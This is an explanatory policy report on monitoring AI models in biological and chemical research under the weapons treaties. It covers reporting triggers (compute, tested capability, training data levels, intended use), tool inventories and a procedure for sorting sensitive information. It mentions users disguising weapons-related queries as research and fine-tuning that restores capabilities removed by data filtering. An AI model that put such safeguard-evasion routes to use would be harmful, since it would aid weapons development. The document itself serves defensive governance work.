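# Transparency and information sharing for monitoring AI in biological and chemical research

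## The AI tools at issue and why they are hard to monitor

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to design proteins and drugs, predict which compounds are poisonous and plan how to make new ones. Nearly all of this work is peaceful, but the abilities behind it are dual use, meaning they can also serve hostile purposes. Some could help a government or a small group make a biological or chemical weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban such weapons, but diplomats wrote both treaties long before AI had a serious role in the laboratory.

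Governments, international organisations and AI developers are working out how an authority could learn which models exist, what they can do and how people use them. The authority might be a national regulator or an international body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). It could ask developers and states for reports, receive warnings about suspicious users and check some of the information it receives. All of this depends on people sharing information that can be dangerous in itself or very valuable to a competitor.

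### Models and robotic laboratories

General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and can do many kinds of task. A biologist might ask one to survey the literature, write code to analyse data or work out why an experiment failed. Some developers also build versions for laboratory science. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers one. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, and this one includes tests in medicinal chemistry and in genomics, the study of whole sets of genes.

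A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules or organisms. These models save researchers time. Instead of making and testing a long series of protein variants, a researcher can rank them on a computer first, then make and test only the promising ones. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that scientists have already used such models to generate working proteins that do not exist in nature.

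Chemical AI models do several jobs, and one product may combine them. Some models generate new molecules with properties the user wants. Others predict how a molecule will behave, including how toxic it is, so that a drug company can drop harmful candidates before paying for further tests. Others plan the synthesis, working backwards from the target molecule to ingredients a laboratory can obtain. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by an expert group, found that these tools already speed up the search for workable synthesis routes. It also warned that someone could misuse them to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise.

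Models produce text, sequences and structures, but turning these into substances takes laboratory work, some of which is now automated. A cloud laboratory uses robots to run experiments that customers order remotely. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one. In 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* described an early step in this direction, a system called Coscientist. It connected a language model to internet search, a programming environment and robotic equipment, and could design, plan and carry out chemistry experiments with little or no human help. Three years later, the OPCW's experts still found automated laboratories mostly in advanced research settings, but they expect commercial platforms and modular equipment to make them more common.

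The tools can also be used together. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Julius Trajano, Jeselyn and Mely Caballero-Anthony pointed out that a language model can help a less experienced researcher use a specialised biological model. A project might therefore start in a chatbot, continue in a free protein-design program and end with an order to a laboratory in another country, and each company would see only its own part.

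### Where an authority could look

Training is the earliest point at which an outsider could notice a model. The largest general-purpose models need so much computing power that few organisations can train one unobserved. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposed that the US government require developers to register large purchases of computing resources and training runs. This would work less well for specialised tools, because a university group can train a useful biological or chemical model on modest equipment, and a register based on computing power would miss it.

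The next opportunity comes at release, when a developer can tell an authority what the model does and how it performed in tests. How much anyone can observe afterwards depends on the form of the release. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives every question. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer seeing the use, so the developer has little more to report about what people do with it.

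For models that stay on company computers, queries are the richest source of information for monitoring. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells one underlying model at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The company learns something from the applications about who its life-science users are and what they work on. Query records can also expose misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

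A query seldom reveals its purpose. In the chemical weapons part of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), Marc-Michael Blum gives the example of a user who asks how to spray farmland more efficiently. The user may be a farmer or may be planning an attack, and the query would read the same either way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sophisticated actors who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and explains that the company therefore launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. This blunt measure also blocked queries from honest biologists.

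Laboratory orders are in some ways the best evidence, since a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Cloud laboratories, makers of synthetic DNA and firms that synthesise chemicals to order all deal with identifiable customers and could keep records of their orders, though it is unclear whether anyone would review them. A state with its own computers and chemists need not place outside orders at all. It can also hide behind an ordinary business. Blum describes how a government might run shell companies that claim to use AI for drug development, or buy a struggling start-up and keep it going as a front, perhaps without the staff knowing. Export control officers would see nothing suspicious in such a firm's purchases, because each would be harmless on its own.

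### A drug company's thought experiment

The best-known demonstration of dual use in chemical AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company. The organisers of a biennial arms control meeting in Switzerland had asked it to speak about how others could misuse its methods. The company's scientists had used computers and AI for decades to improve human health, and they wrote afterwards that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". As an experiment, they reversed the aim of a model they normally used to find safe medicines. Within hours it had generated about 40,000 candidate molecules with high predicted toxicity. Most were new, and some were predicted to be more toxic than a known nerve agent.

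Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an account of the exercise in 2022. The company had worked with Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. Nobody made any of the molecules, and the team kept the list of them private for security reasons. Blum points out that other groups therefore cannot study how toxic the compounds really are. The figure of 40,000 is likely to remain a count of predictions.

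King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports the team's concern that many companies offer chemical synthesis and that few if any checks would stop a customer from ordering a new and extremely toxic agent. Their recommendations included offering models through an online interface, with code and data available on request, so that developers keep some control over use. They also wanted a hotline for reporting to the authorities anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than therapy.

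Vijay Pande, a Stanford professor who leads a life-sciences fund of more than $3 billion at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was not alarmed. He wrote on social media in 2023 that molecules are toxic quite easily, which is part of why drug design is so hard. On this view, an AI model that finds toxic molecules is neither new nor frightening. In a newspaper article the same year, Pande argued that restricting what AI can understand of biology and chemistry would be far more dangerous than the weapons risk.

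Blum answers that toxicity is relative. A chemical weapon needs both extremely high toxicity and physical properties that make it usable, and very few substances have both. The states that once held chemical arsenals produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the cold war. Designing an effective weapon may therefore be as hard as designing an effective drug. This is a good reply to Pande, but it also makes the original result less alarming. If toxicity alone does not make a weapon, far fewer than 40,000 of the molecules selected for predicted toxicity could be used as weapons.

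Blum made a sceptical case in 2022, in a response titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". He argued that known agents are already toxic enough and fairly easy to make, and that developing, producing and testing a new one would be unreliable and, for most groups, a waste of scarce resources. The history of the Islamic State supports this argument. The group had considerable means and produced a chemical agent long known to armies, though of poor quality. It had little success using the agent because it could not turn it into a working weapon, a problem that a better molecule would not have solved. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* reasoned similarly about disease. Many had trouble explaining why anyone planning to misuse biology would need AI, given how deadly biology already is.

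The argument is strong against the fear of amateurs with novel poisons, but it doesn't rule out two other dangers. One is that AI helps people with known poisons. Blum thinks the real threat from non-state groups is a system that guides them and supplies knowledge they lack. The other is that AI may help governments find novel substances. Blum expects that a government breaking the CWC today would more probably want small amounts for sabotage or deniable attacks than the large stockpiles of the cold war, and a novel substance has real advantages for such a government. Blum also expects that it may be interested in new agents of low lethality, and work on these could pass for research on riot control or pharmaceuticals.

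Evidence from late 2026 fits this division. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic kept that judgement for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that the test method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), written by outside testers, found the stronger of the two models highly capable in biology, but with no distinct step change from earlier models.

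### What the treaties prohibit

Both treaties define the offence by its purpose. The BWC forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin or method of production, unless disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose justifies both the type and the quantity. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous virus that a ministry would be forbidden to keep for a bomb.

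The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Chaudhry and Klein use a short definition from the OPCW, in which a chemical weapon is any chemical whose toxicity someone deliberately uses to kill or injure. The treaty's own definition also covers chemicals that no one has used yet. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection, and held in types and quantities that match that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion (the term is unrelated to general-purpose AI models). Under this rule, the ban covers a new molecule proposed by a computer as soon as someone starts to develop it as a weapon, even if the molecule is not on any official list.

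The CWC lists chemicals in three "schedules", and much of the routine declaration and inspection follows them. The OPCW group noted that future chemicals of concern may not appear there. The treaty's prohibition is wider than this routine reporting, so a state that developed a wholly new agent would break the treaty without necessarily having handled any of the substances that inspectors ordinarily ask about.

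Neither the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) mentions algorithms. This is mainly because both treaties ban activities by their purpose and so don't need a list of methods, though negotiators at the time also had no reason to consider algorithms. A list of methods would have become outdated quickly and covered much peaceful research. Blum stresses that developing a chemical weapon violates the CWC whether or not AI helps. The gap is in reporting, because neither treaty requires a government to tell the others about a model, a set of training data or a robotic laboratory as such. A state can therefore have all three without any of them appearing in its declarations.

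### Transparency, monitoring and verification

Officials and researchers often use the terms transparency, monitoring and verification loosely. Transparency means making information about an activity available to others, whether publicly or to a limited group, as when a company publishes the results of its safety tests. Monitoring is the continuing collection and review of such information by an authority, which might compare this year's results with last year's and ask about the differences. Verification is an agreed procedure for judging whether a party keeps its obligations. It is the hardest of the three to obtain from sovereign states because it requires a rule to judge against and someone with the right to check.

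Under the CWC's verification system, members declare relevant chemicals and facilities, and OPCW inspectors visit the facilities. The BWC has no such system. Its members are instead asked for confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are yearly reports on matters such as laboratories, biodefence programmes and outbreaks. In 1991 the members set up an expert group known as VEREX, which identified 21 possible verification measures, from studying scientific publications to visiting sites. Negotiators then spent years on a binding agreement, but the talks collapsed in 2001. One of the main arguments against the agreement was that the proposed measures were not feasible and would add little to compliance. In 2022 the members agreed to a working group whose agenda again includes compliance and verification.

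In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation in Washington, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) place transparency measures on a spectrum. At one end are today's confidence-building measures, which they consider necessary but insufficient. At the other is a full verification regime, and they report that biosecurity experts still disagree about whether one is practical. Biology is spread throughout the economy and is more deeply dual use than the technologies covered by other arms control agreements. They call everything in between "enhanced transparency", which includes analysing public data and visiting sites to take samples. For Southeast Asia, RSIS commentators similarly recommend voluntary reporting on AI and biotechnology because formal verification is out of reach.

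A government with a secret weapons programme will leave it out of voluntary reports. Stiefel and colleagues argue that enhanced transparency still makes such a programme harder to hide, because the government must keep a false story consistent across many sources.

Their framework divides a weapons programme into capacity, capability and intent. Capacity covers resources such as buildings, equipment, staff and money, and is the easiest to observe, sometimes from a satellite. Capability is the knowledge needed to use those resources. Intent is the motive, which is perhaps the most important of the three to establish and certainly the most difficult. Observers have long relied on the first two as clues to the third. A large secure laboratory or the recruitment of certain specialists, for example, gave them grounds for asking questions. AI software weakens these clues. The OPCW experts warn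 that the traditional indicators of weapons-related work may change when chemists depend less on hands-on expertise and can reach equipment remotely. Using a downloaded model requires no new building, and a programme may no longer need to recruit a specialist for every step.

Large programmes remain easier to find than small ones. Chemical weapons for a battlefield need munitions, storage and trained troops, and Blum considers the CWC's verification tools effective at those stages. The few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination leave much less to detect. An authority would therefore most need information about AI use at the design stage and in small-scale work generally, where the existing treaties provide the least information.

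### What a useful report gives away

Authorities learn almost nothing from a statement that an AI model passed its safety tests. To judge the danger, they would want more detail, including what the testers asked, which hard problems the model solved, where its safeguards failed and what suspicious users were trying to do. But the same details would help someone who wanted to build a weapon choose a tool and decide which approaches are worth the effort. Specialists call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

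Sharing detailed information can also harm companies and laboratories that have done nothing wrong. A drug company's queries to a chemical model reveal which diseases it is working on and which compounds it favours, often before it has a patent. This information may be most of what a young company owns. A government defence institute that tests whether a model could help an attacker learns where its own country's protection is weak, and sharing the results would reveal those weaknesses. It may also alarm neighbouring countries, because research on defending against an agent can look very much like research on using it as a weapon.

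Withholding detail also makes a result harder to verify. Urbina and colleagues withheld their list of 40,000 molecules for a reason few people would dispute, and outsiders have had to take the result on trust ever since. This mattered little because the team had volunteered the finding and had no motive to understate it. But a government that receives a similar summary from a rival, with the sensitive parts removed, cannot tell whether the rival cut them to protect the public or to hide a weapons programme.

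## Choosing which models and data must be reported

An authority cannot read a report on every model. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, lists 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, so requiring reports on all of them would waste researchers' time and the authority's. A reporting duty therefore needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model that obliges its developer to report it. Proposals so far rely on four triggers: how much computing the training took, what the model can do in tests, what data it was trained on, and what its developer built it for.

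### Training compute

The United States based its reporting requirement on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is the easiest trigger to measure. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report a model to the Department of Commerce if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, presumably because even the largest biological models are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

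Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For language models, and roughly for other models built like them, the usual formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the units of data it reads, such as pieces of words or single letters of DNA. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameters.

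Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 22 times the biological threshold. A hypothetical but realistic generator of drug-like molecules, with 10 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, would need 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about 1/170,000 of the biological threshold, which would not have applied anyway because descriptions of small molecules are not biological sequences. The generator would have faced the general threshold, which is about 170 million times the number of operations it needs.

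A compute threshold is close to useless for chemistry. One graphics processor could train the imaginary generator in a few days at most, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover almost any model a university laboratory trains.

In biology the threshold covers the largest models, but size may be a poor guide to danger. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that computing power strongly predicts what a chatbot can do, but that the link is an open question for biological tools. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit these tools more than computing power does. It also found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its data, about one in five, are fine-tuned, meaning that they are existing models trained a little further on specialised data. This extra training may take very few operations and still make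 a model much better at a particular task, so a rule that counts only new operations would miss such a model.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a new model may fall below the threshold even if it is as capable as earlier models that exceeded it. An authority could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would also cover a larger number of ordinary models.

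The US threshold ended before this problem could affect it. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the reporting duty (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, 2025). Several US states have since passed laws on frontier developers, but these target the companies behind the largest general-purpose models. In June 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* still found no legally binding requirements to reduce the risk of misuse from biological models.

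### Measured capability

An authority could require reporting based on what a model can do, regardless of its size. Pannu and colleagues proposed a list of "capabilities of concern" for this purpose. They based the list on a 2024 US government policy on risky laboratory research, which names the kinds of experimental results that call for a risk assessment, and worked out how an AI model might help produce each one.

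Pannu and colleagues divide the list into two parts. The first covers nine outcomes for pathogens and toxins in general, such as making a disease more severe, helping a pathogen escape diagnostic tests or producing a new toxin. The second covers four outcomes for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the researchers want developers to test for these first. When they wrote, the only matching AI capability they considered fully demonstrated was generating virus variants that evade existing immunity.

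A simpler approach would be to list dangerous pathogens and require a report on any model that deals with them. Such lists are easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues accept that they work for controlling access to whole organisms. But they are a poor way to decide which AI models must be reported, because someone may use a model to transfer a dangerous trait to an organism that isn't on any list. A list can also lead people to assume that anything missing from it is safe.

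The emphasis on pandemics suits biology better than chemistry. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so the design of toxic molecules appears only in the lower-priority part of the list. The OPCW or a national chemical authority would need its own version of the list. In March 2026, the OPCW expert group took up the general idea under the name "red-flag" tests and suggested that vendors of synthesis-planning tools could run similar tests before release.

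The form of a test depends on the model. A chatbot can answer questions, but a DNA model cannot converse, so testers give it a computational task. For Evo 2, testers reused ProteinGym, a public set of exercises in predicting how mutations affect proteins. Pannu and colleagues want a threshold set before the test, along with an agreed response if a model crosses it. Otherwise, a developer whose finished model gets a worrying score can dispute what the score means.

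If a model designs a new protein, scientists have to make it to know for certain whether it works, and making a dangerous protein to test a safety rule could cause an accident. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a harmless task stands in for the harmful one. The harmless task has to be similar enough that success at it predicts success at the harmful one, which is hard to confirm without doing the dangerous experiment.

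It is less clear who should do the testing. Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to create standard tests together, and the American, British and European authorities had begun such work. Developers would run many of the tests themselves. Some companies already keep their biological tests secret because the questions are an information hazard, so Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for developers to share them with one another and with governments. Academic groups have less money for this work. Many signed a voluntary promise to test their models before release, but it did not define which capabilities to look for.

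Few developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found reported evaluations for only 2.3% of the models in its inventory. Leading general-purpose models made up 68% of that group, which leaves about nine others. If developers had to report only when a test went badly, a careless developer could avoid reporting by not testing. The authority would have to require testing as well as reporting, and would need another criterion for deciding who must test.

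The result also comes late, because a developer cannot measure a model's abilities until it has trained the model, and by then it may have set a publication date. With an open-weight model, a warning after release is of little use because nobody can recall the copies.

Testing a chatbot or a biological tool by itself can also miss risks that arise when an AI agent uses the tool. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents built on language models could carry out the first steps of using specialised biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes two resulting risks. Agents may let less skilled people use advanced tools, and they may help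 experts produce something more harmful than they could have produced alone.

### Training data

A model's data are settled before training begins, which makes them an attractive early trigger for reporting. In February 2025, researchers met to mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had drawn up safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 of them backed an appeal to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons, including through controls on data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, turned the idea of data controls into a proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels. The 100 endorsements were for the earlier, more general appeal, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) attributed them to the framework itself.

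The details are in a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts data into levels from 0 to 4 by what an AI model could learn from them. The levels focus on viruses. Eukaryotes, in the table below, are the large group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

| Level | Data covered | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
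| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on variants with traits enhanced beyond those of known natural viruses | Screening in advance |

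The proposal is mainly about who may obtain the data, but the same levels can be used to decide which models need a report. They would apply only to newly created data, so data that is already public would be unaffected. An independent US board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would bind companies as well as universities, whereas many older US research rules bind only institutions that take government grants.

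All this assumes that a model trained without dangerous data lacks the dangerous ability, and some evidence supports that. One version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and it performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

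Fine-tuning can restore the ability. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier genomic model whose academic developers had also left out these viruses. The developers released the model openly, and within a few weeks other scientists had fine-tuned it on the missing kind of data. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that leaving out the data had done little to reduce the real risk.

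In a later experiment, some of the researchers behind the data levels fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, then tested it on similar sequences they had held back. The model predicted these better than before, and it also got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues report the comparison with Evo 2 as released, which shows that fine-tuning restores some ability. Testing whether it restores all of it would require a version of Evo 2 trained on the viruses from the start.

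These results count against filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, but they strengthen the case for monitoring the data. If fine-tuning on a particular collection can restore an ability, it matters who holds that collection. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that well-controlled data would make it safer to release models openly. Controlling data works best for detailed new laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce, and can do little about the many viral sequences that anyone can already download.

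The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their scheme. They assume that training a model on measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on the genetic sequence alone, because biology is too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behavior from its sequence. But several models already predict how well viruses will fare from sequences alone. If large models keep improving at this, the levels would protect the wrong data and need revision.

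Restricting access to data could also slow research in an emergency. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when rapid sharing mattered most. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to decide whether an outbreak was significant, and in the first weeks scientists may need the restricted data to find out.

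Chemistry has no equivalent of these levels, and one would be hard to write. For example, a requirement to report every model trained on toxicity data would cover much of the pharmaceutical industry.

### Intended use

Chatbots acquire biological skills that nobody intended, but many specialised models are built for a single purpose that their developers can describe when they apply for funding. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of EVEScape, which its developers built to predict the mutations that let viruses escape immune responses. An authority or a funder could have recognised its dual-use potential from the project proposal.

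Existing policies that use this trigger are mostly voluntary. The 2024 US policy behind Pannu and colleagues' list recommended that institutions review computer models that directly enable the design of a new biological agent or toxin, or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing the policy, but no new version had appeared a year later. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice on similar work. A group of funders convened by NTI has promised to review projects for biosecurity before funding them, but its guidance does not yet cover work done purely on computers.

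If a reporting rule depends on purpose, it should be based on the ability a developer is trying to create, not on whether the developer intends harm. The weapons treaties use intent to cause harm as their test, and almost every developer could honestly say they have none. For example, a developer might want to predict immune escape because it can help in designing vaccines that keep working as a virus changes. Developers should explain such reasons in the report itself.

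The European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk exclude models used only for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues point out. The exemption is meant to protect research, but it could leave out most biological models, because research is their main use.

Intended use also reveals little about models without a narrow purpose. Evo 2 is a foundation model, a general base that others adapt to more tasks than its developers can list. A stated purpose also doesn't bind later users. The generator at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had an honest purpose until the company's own scientists reversed it for their experiment. And a researcher who expects a review to delay a grant has a reason to make the project sound more routine.

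### Inventories of existing tools

Authorities can use outside research as well as developers' own reports. Researchers have started to list and rate the tools, which gives some idea of how many models a rule would affect.

RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for a Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for tools that should be reviewed individually. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Nearly a quarter of the tools were rated Red, but that share can't be generalised to all biological models because the sample was of advanced tools.

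RAND is developing a continuously updated version. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the detailed assessments. Developers will also be able to estimate their model's risk by entering its features into a calculator, which could help an honest developer decide whether a reporting rule applies.

Epoch AI ran a much broader search, which covered three databases of scientific papers and returned about 34,000 results. It used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract facts from the rest, and researchers examined 72 notable models by hand. Only 3.2% of all the models had any documented safeguard against misuse. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose models and 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models, among the others.

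The researchers also checked by hand every safeguard the software had found. This removed false positives but not the software's omissions, so the true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher. The inventory also includes little of what drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. Even allowing generously for both problems, safeguards on specialised models are rare.

A developer may know little about how a model is used after release. In the inventory, about 58% of the models came with public code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their trained parameters. Only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface, where the developer could monitor the queries.

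A complete list of powerful tools that lack safeguards would also help people who want to misuse them. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from the public version of its database and shares them on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

For chemistry, the OPCW expert group made a more modest proposal: the organisation's staff should keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The tools range from online subscriptions and software inside company networks to free programs that run on a personal computer. Staff would note which vendors check their users or block dangerous requests, then contact those whose tools matter most and explain the risks under the CWC.

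The list would impose no obligations on vendors, and inclusion would not count as approval. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so a list it compiles itself is probably the most it can do without new authority from its members. The list will be least effective for open-source tools, although the group singles these out for attention, because a free program may have no vendor to contact, only a few volunteers or a doctoral student who has since left the project.

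### A combined rule

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* combines two of the triggers. It proposes a review before development if the developer can reasonably expect a model to have a capability of concern, or if the training data include anything from Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4. The expected capability draws on intended use, and the data trigger requires less judgement from the developer. The paper has institutions, companies and funders in mind as reviewers, and would start with voluntary reviews. An authority could turn the same idea into a reporting duty with three steps:

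1. Before training or fine-tuning a model, the developer sends a short notice if it aims for or reasonably expects a listed capability, or if it will use more than a set quantity of data from levels 1 to 4.
2. The developer tests every model that needed a notice, and every biological model above a compute threshold, for the listed capabilities. For open-weight models it also tests how far fine-tuning can restore what filtering removed.
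3. If a result crosses a threshold fixed in advance, the developer sends a full report before release.

Compute has a smaller role here than in the 2023 order. It is used only to identify large general models, built without a particular ability in mind, that must be tested. Evo 2 would need no notice for its data, because its developers left out the relevant viruses, but it would have to be tested because of its size. Anyone who later fine-tuned it on human viruses would have to send a notice. EVEScape would require a notice from the start.

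The quantity set in the first step can greatly change how many models the rule covers. The original proposal counts any data from levels 1 to 4, and general protein databases include viral proteins. In Epoch AI's inventory, 159 models used the Protein Data Bank and 93 used UniProt, the two most popular collections. Read literally, the rule could cover many of these models, including ones for designing industrial enzymes. By contrast, 38 models, under 4% of those with known training data, used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Requiring a minimum quantity of viral data would keep the rule closer to that smaller group.

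Developers would still have to report some harmless projects. Level 1 includes viruses that infect plants, so a model for protecting potatoes could qualify, as could one for designing the modified viruses that carry gene therapies. The burden is tolerable if the notice takes an hour to complete, but if it leads to months of waiting, developers may move to a country without the rule, a danger that *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* acknowledges.

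Chemical models would need different wording. Until there is an agreed list of chemical capabilities, an authority could follow the OPCW group's priorities and ask for notices about synthesis-planning tools that anyone can use without verification. That would miss molecule generators used only inside a drug company, like the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Extending the duty to all such generators would cover much of the industry, even though the models' owners mostly want to avoid toxicity.

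The rule would miss other cases too. Experts may disagree about what a developer could "reasonably" have expected, and a dishonest developer can claim to have expected nothing. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home may not know about the duty to report. A general-purpose agent might make a modest biological tool far more useful than either developer foresaw. No one would send a notice about that combination, because the agent's developer did not build the tool and the tool's developer never tested it with an agent.

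## Deciding who may see what

Some items in a report on a biological or chemical AI model are safe to publish and others are information hazards, so an authority has to sort them one by one. It can publish an item, share it with vetted people outside government, keep it within government, or ask the developer not to record it.

Many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose research that others could misuse, according to a working paper from RAND. The paper offers scientists, funders and research managers a two-part, tiered assessment for such decisions. An authority that receives reports on AI models needs a similar assessment that is simple enough for officials to apply to hundreds of items.

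### A sorting procedure

The authority could ask five questions about each item, in this order:

1. Would it help an attacker? If not, skip to question 4.
2. Would it help defenders? If so, name the people who could act on it, such as a company that could repair a flaw.
3. Is it already available? If anyone can find it in an equally usable form, restricting it achieves little.
4. Could someone combine it with other items to learn more? If so, judge the combination, not the item alone.
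5. Can a summary serve instead? If so, give the summary to the wider audience and the detail only to those who need it.

The authority should publish an item if it gives an attacker no real help, alone or combined with other information. Who receives any other item depends largely on the answer to the second question. The authority should share the item with vetted recipients when companies or scientists can fix the problem. It should keep the item within government when only a state can act on it, or when sharing it would expose a weakness in national defences. Trade secrets may also need to stay within government, because the vetted recipients could include the developer's competitors.

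Leaving an item unrecorded makes sense only if the record would help an attacker a great deal and defenders hardly at all. Inspectors cannot later examine what was never recorded, so the developer should at least note what kind of item it left out and why.

The third question is easy to answer too quickly. A fact in an old thesis is technically public, but few people know it is there or whether it is right. If a government repeats it in an official report, an attacker learns that the fact exists and that it is right.

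The authority also needs a way to vet people. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to decide which users of a risky tool are legitimate and how to verify it. The framework draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. Its two principles are that access should depend on the tool's risk and that developers should balance security against fair access. The authority could apply the same checks to people who want to read restricted reports, but mistakes would be harder to correct because it can't take back what someone has read the way a developer can cut off a user who turns out to be dishonest.

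### Items that become dangerous together

The fourth question is the hardest. Biologists discussed it at an April 2025 workshop on publishing computational research, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). One participant gave an abstract example in which an earlier study has shown how to get from A to B, and a new one would show how to get from B to C. A reviewer who looks only at the new study may find nothing wrong with it, although publishing it would complete a route from A to C.

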